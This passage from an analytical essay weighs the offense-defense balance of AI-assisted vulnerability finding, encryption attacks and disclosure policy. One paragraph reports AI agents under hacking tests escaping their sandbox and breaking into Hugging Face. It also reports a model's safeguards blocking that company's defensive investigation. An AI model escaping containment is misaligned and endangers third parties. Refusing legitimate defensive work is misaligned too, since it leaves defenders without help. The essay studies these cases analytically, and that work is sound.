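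Defenders can also protect software by making attackers find more than one flaw. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that Firefox runs each website in a separate compartment, so attackers try to combine a flaw in the code that displays pages with one in the compartment. In the ten-flaw model with instant patching and x = 0.9, requiring any two usable flaws instead of one lowers the attacker's chance of success from 61 to 23 percent. Engineers can build such layers without knowing where the flaws are.

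### Messages recorded today

A patch stops future break-ins, but it can't protect a message that an eavesdropper has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they can decrypt it, as Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*.

Suppose a clinic sends a patient's record in 2027 that should stay private for 30 years. The clinic replaces its encryption in 2030, and an attack on the old method becomes practical in 2040. Although the clinic acted ten years earlier, anyone who recorded the message can then read it, 17 years before it should stop being private. The earlier model of exposure treats targets as safe once they have the repair, but this repair never protects the message that was already recorded. The risk falls only if people lose interest in what the message contains, which may happen over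 time.

Signatures are different because an attacker who learns to forge one gains nothing if everyone has already stopped accepting that signature method. Replacing the method in time therefore removes most of the danger. The main exception is equipment that can't be updated. In *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

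Publishing an attack on encryption can therefore do harm even after every user has switched to something better. It would help anyone who has recorded encrypted messages but doesn't know the attack, probably an intelligence service in most cases. This is a reason to wait longer before publishing than it takes to replace the equipment, including for the weaknesses withheld in 2026. The reason gets weaker each year as the recorded messages age, and it doesn't apply to attacks on encryption that nobody has used for secrets.

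### Unequal defenders

An attacker can choose the weakest target, while defenders have to protect every target. If each of 100 organizations has a 1 percent chance of falling to an attack, each can reasonably feel safe, but an attacker who tries them all has a 63 percent chance of getting into at least one.

Some targets are much weaker than others. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter article from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes a campaign against print-management software that began on August 31. One person directed a few hundred AI agents, which wrote attacks for two flaws that had become public four days earlier. The agents broke into their first victim in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The attacker used a cheap open-weight model, so restricting the best American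 models would not have prevented the attack.

Four days may be enough for a company with a security team on call, but few schools have one. According to Hendrix and Faler (2026) in *Bugmageddon?*, Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Patching faster can be risky even for rich organizations. In November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, and press reports suggested that hurried patches had caused some of the trouble. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that defenders in critical sectors hesitate to use AI tools because there is no standard way to check that the tools are reliable. A hospital may have to cancel operations if its tool fails, whereas an attacker can usually try again.

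Giving the two sides of the ten-flaw model different chances of finding a flaw shows the effect of this inequality. With instant patching, an attacker who finds 10 percent of the flaws has only a 10 percent chance of succeeding against a defender who finds 90 percent. If those numbers are reversed, the attacker is almost certain to succeed. Giving a powerful tool to large companies first puts them in the favorable position, but a small water company that runs its own software is in the unfavorable one as soon as attackers get a comparable tool.

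Safeguards can also block a defender during an emergency. In 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. Happe and colleagues recount that Hugging Face wanted to investigate with Anthropic's Opus, but the model's safeguards blocked the work, so the company used an open-weight model. This is a good argument for open weights, or at least for approving defenders before they need help.

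### Defensive work that helps attackers

The break-in at Hugging Face began as a safety test of a model's hacking ability, which developers measure to find out how dangerous the model is. Publishing a repair can also cause harm, because attackers can work backward from a patch to the flaw. Ezra and Zhang cite Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, who thinks AI has made this easier. They add that in October, details of two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind most websites, leaked before a patch was ready. Attackers were trying to exploit the flaws on Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix appeared.

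An attacker can also pose as a helper and send a project a bug fix that secretly adds a flaw. Happe and colleagues cite research estimating that this costs about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and that automatic checks catch only around 62 percent of such attempts. A maintainer with hundreds of real flaws to repair has good reason to accept help and little time to check it. Flooding maintainers with reports may therefore make this attack easier, even if every report is accurate.

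Defenders should still test models and publish patches. Users cannot install a patch that is kept secret. But a reviewer who classifies such work as a "good use" will overlook the precautions it needs, such as isolating tests properly or getting updates to users soon after a fix becomes public.

### Do AI research agents widen the gaps?

AI agents speed up work that a computer can check, so their effect depends on which steps remain slow. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect fields where computers can verify results to advance fastest. An AI agent can propose a new drug, but the trials that follow can take a decade. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years despite better computer methods.

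The gap between attack and defense could widen in biology. Attackers and defenders both need a laboratory and real experiments, and AI doesn't remove that obstacle. But an attacker doesn't have to prove to a regulator that a product is safe, or make enough of it for a whole population. Defenses that run on computers, such as screening DNA orders, can keep up with attacks much more easily than vaccines. Encryption has a similar problem, since an AI system may find an attack in days while owners of old equipment need years to replace it.

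For software, some evidence favors attackers and some favors defenders. Mozilla makes the best case for defenders. When only skilled people could find certain flaws, attackers had an advantage because they could spend months looking for one, while defenders had to look everywhere. AI removes that advantage by letting both sides search with little effort. Mozilla found no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, and concludes that "the defects are finite." It concedes in a footnote that AI-written code might become too complicated for people to understand, and that flaws could then multiply as fast as the ability to find them grows.

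Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favors defenders if they can patch quickly and get the fixes to users. Mozilla can do both because it employs its own programmers and updates Firefox automatically, but few volunteer projects can. Two months later, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier noted that almost none of the flaws Anthropic had reported had been patched, and called the company's refusal to release details a big problem. He also denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's experience suggests otherwise, though it wasn't a controlled comparison.

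Hendrix and Faler note that by mid-November 2026, the year's total of publicly disclosed flaws had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that in the same analysis, the flaws AI finds are more likely to let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer. Once a flaw is disclosed, somebody can fix it, so these totals alone don't show that users are less safe.

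The effect can change within a year, as it did for the networking tool cURL. In 2025 AI-written reports flooded the project, and the share of reports that described real flaws fell from a long-term 15 percent to 5 percent. The project stopped paying for reports in early 2026. The reports then improved so much that maintainers now spend hours a day on good ones. The maintainers have also begun using AI tools themselves. Happe and colleagues conclude from this and other evidence that AI agents favor attackers in the short term and may later help defenders who can't afford professional testing today.

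Speeding up a single defensive step may not be enough. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models open flaws as a queue. In one example, flaws and attacks arrive four times as fast while defenders keep their old pace, and the backlog grows sharply. In an example from *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), AI speeds up patching, but attackers still multiply without limit because defenders discover flaws too slowly. Both examples use chosen numbers rather than measurements. Open-source projects are currently short of people to check and repair flaws, so more AI help would do the most good in those steps.

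AI agents are therefore probably narrowing the gap for companies that control both their code and its updates, and widening it for nearly everyone else. More money for maintainers could soon change the outcome for those without that control.

### Costs outside attack and defense

In the ten-flaw model with instant patching, the attacker has a 61 percent chance of success whether each side finds a tenth of the flaws or nine tenths, but both sides have to search far more to find nine tenths. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* makes a related argument about states that choose how heavily to arm. It concludes that a middling advantage for attackers is the worst case, because states must arm heavily to deter attacks and the wars that still happen are large. The result doesn't carry over directly to AI developers, who aren't states and don't deter one another with weapons, but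 it is still a useful warning that a contest can consume a lot of resources even when neither side gains from it.

Publication can also speed up competition between developers. A better training method lets rivals release stronger models sooner, which gives maintainers less time to deal with one batch of flaws before the next arrives. A list of good and bad uses would omit this harm, because it doesn't require anyone to misuse the research. Announcing a model but withholding it doesn't necessarily prevent the harm, because rivals still learn what is possible and some of them will want to match it.

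Withholding findings also concentrates knowledge. According to the security company VulnCheck, only 9.8 percent of Project Glasswing's findings had reached the people who maintain the software five months into the project. Anthropic had good reasons to check its findings before reporting them, and some were surely mistaken. But for months one company held a long list of suspected weaknesses in other people's programs, and that list would have been very valuable to a thief. The encryption findings of 2026 put a few firms and government agencies in a similar position.

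Access to the models is also concentrated. Happe and colleagues report that American companies made over 52 percent of the models in use in May 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, and Chinese companies made more than 35 percent. They worry about how this affects Europe and poorer countries. They also report that the American government opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos. An organization in Kenya or Portugal may therefore depend on decisions in which it has no say, even when everyone involved wants to help defenders.

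Some harms occur without an attacker, such as those from laboratory accidents or misplaced trust in a model. Grasso (2026), in *Upstream Dual-Use*, argues that institutions come to treat AI systems as authorities because of how developers train and validate them, and then shift responsibility for decisions onto the systems. Grasso's examples include COMPAS, which American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, and Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly demanded repayment from people on welfare. The officials were using these systems as intended. Grasso doesn't test this hypothesis, and calling such failures "dual-use" stretches the term further than seems helpful. But a review that looks only for misuse would miss them, so somebody else needs to ask what a system's tests have established.

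### Intentions, and the case for asking anyway

In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, the bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones criticizes ethical debates that focus on researchers' intentions. Health agencies supported contact-tracing apps during the COVID-19 pandemic to save lives, but the apps also raised concerns about long-term surveillance. Knowing that the developers meant well would not have helped anyone judge that risk. Misuse depends on the intentions of the people who get the result later, and the researchers usually don't know who those people are.

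Williams-Jones describes two ways people misuse the idea of dual use. Some treat it as an accusation of recklessness, which makes researchers less willing to talk about risks. Others use it to justify broad restrictions without careful analysis, which protects institutions more than the public. The 2026 American policy on pathogen research could be criticized for the second misuse because it defines a significant consequence so loosely.

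But Williams-Jones wants to keep the concept of dual use, and considers it valuable when it makes people ask who can notice a risk and what they can do about it. Responsibility is spread among researchers, funders, institutions and governments, and none of them controls the whole path from an idea to its use. Williams-Jones doesn't explain how to divide the work among them, which is a serious gap because each can leave it to the others.

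Dual-use review can still be worth having because without it, nobody may ask about misuse, and a crude question asked early can do more good than a precise analysis after publication. Nobody asked about misuse when officials approved Fouchier's bird flu project, whereas Microsoft's researchers got a warning at a workshop before they had distributed their work on DNA screening.

That is a good reason to ask whether the research has harmful uses, but knowing that it does isn't enough to decide what to do. Reviewers of the flaw-finding tool, for example, could also ask what share of the reported flaws users are likely to have patched by the release date. If it is one in eight, the researchers should probably find money or people for repairs before they improve the search further.
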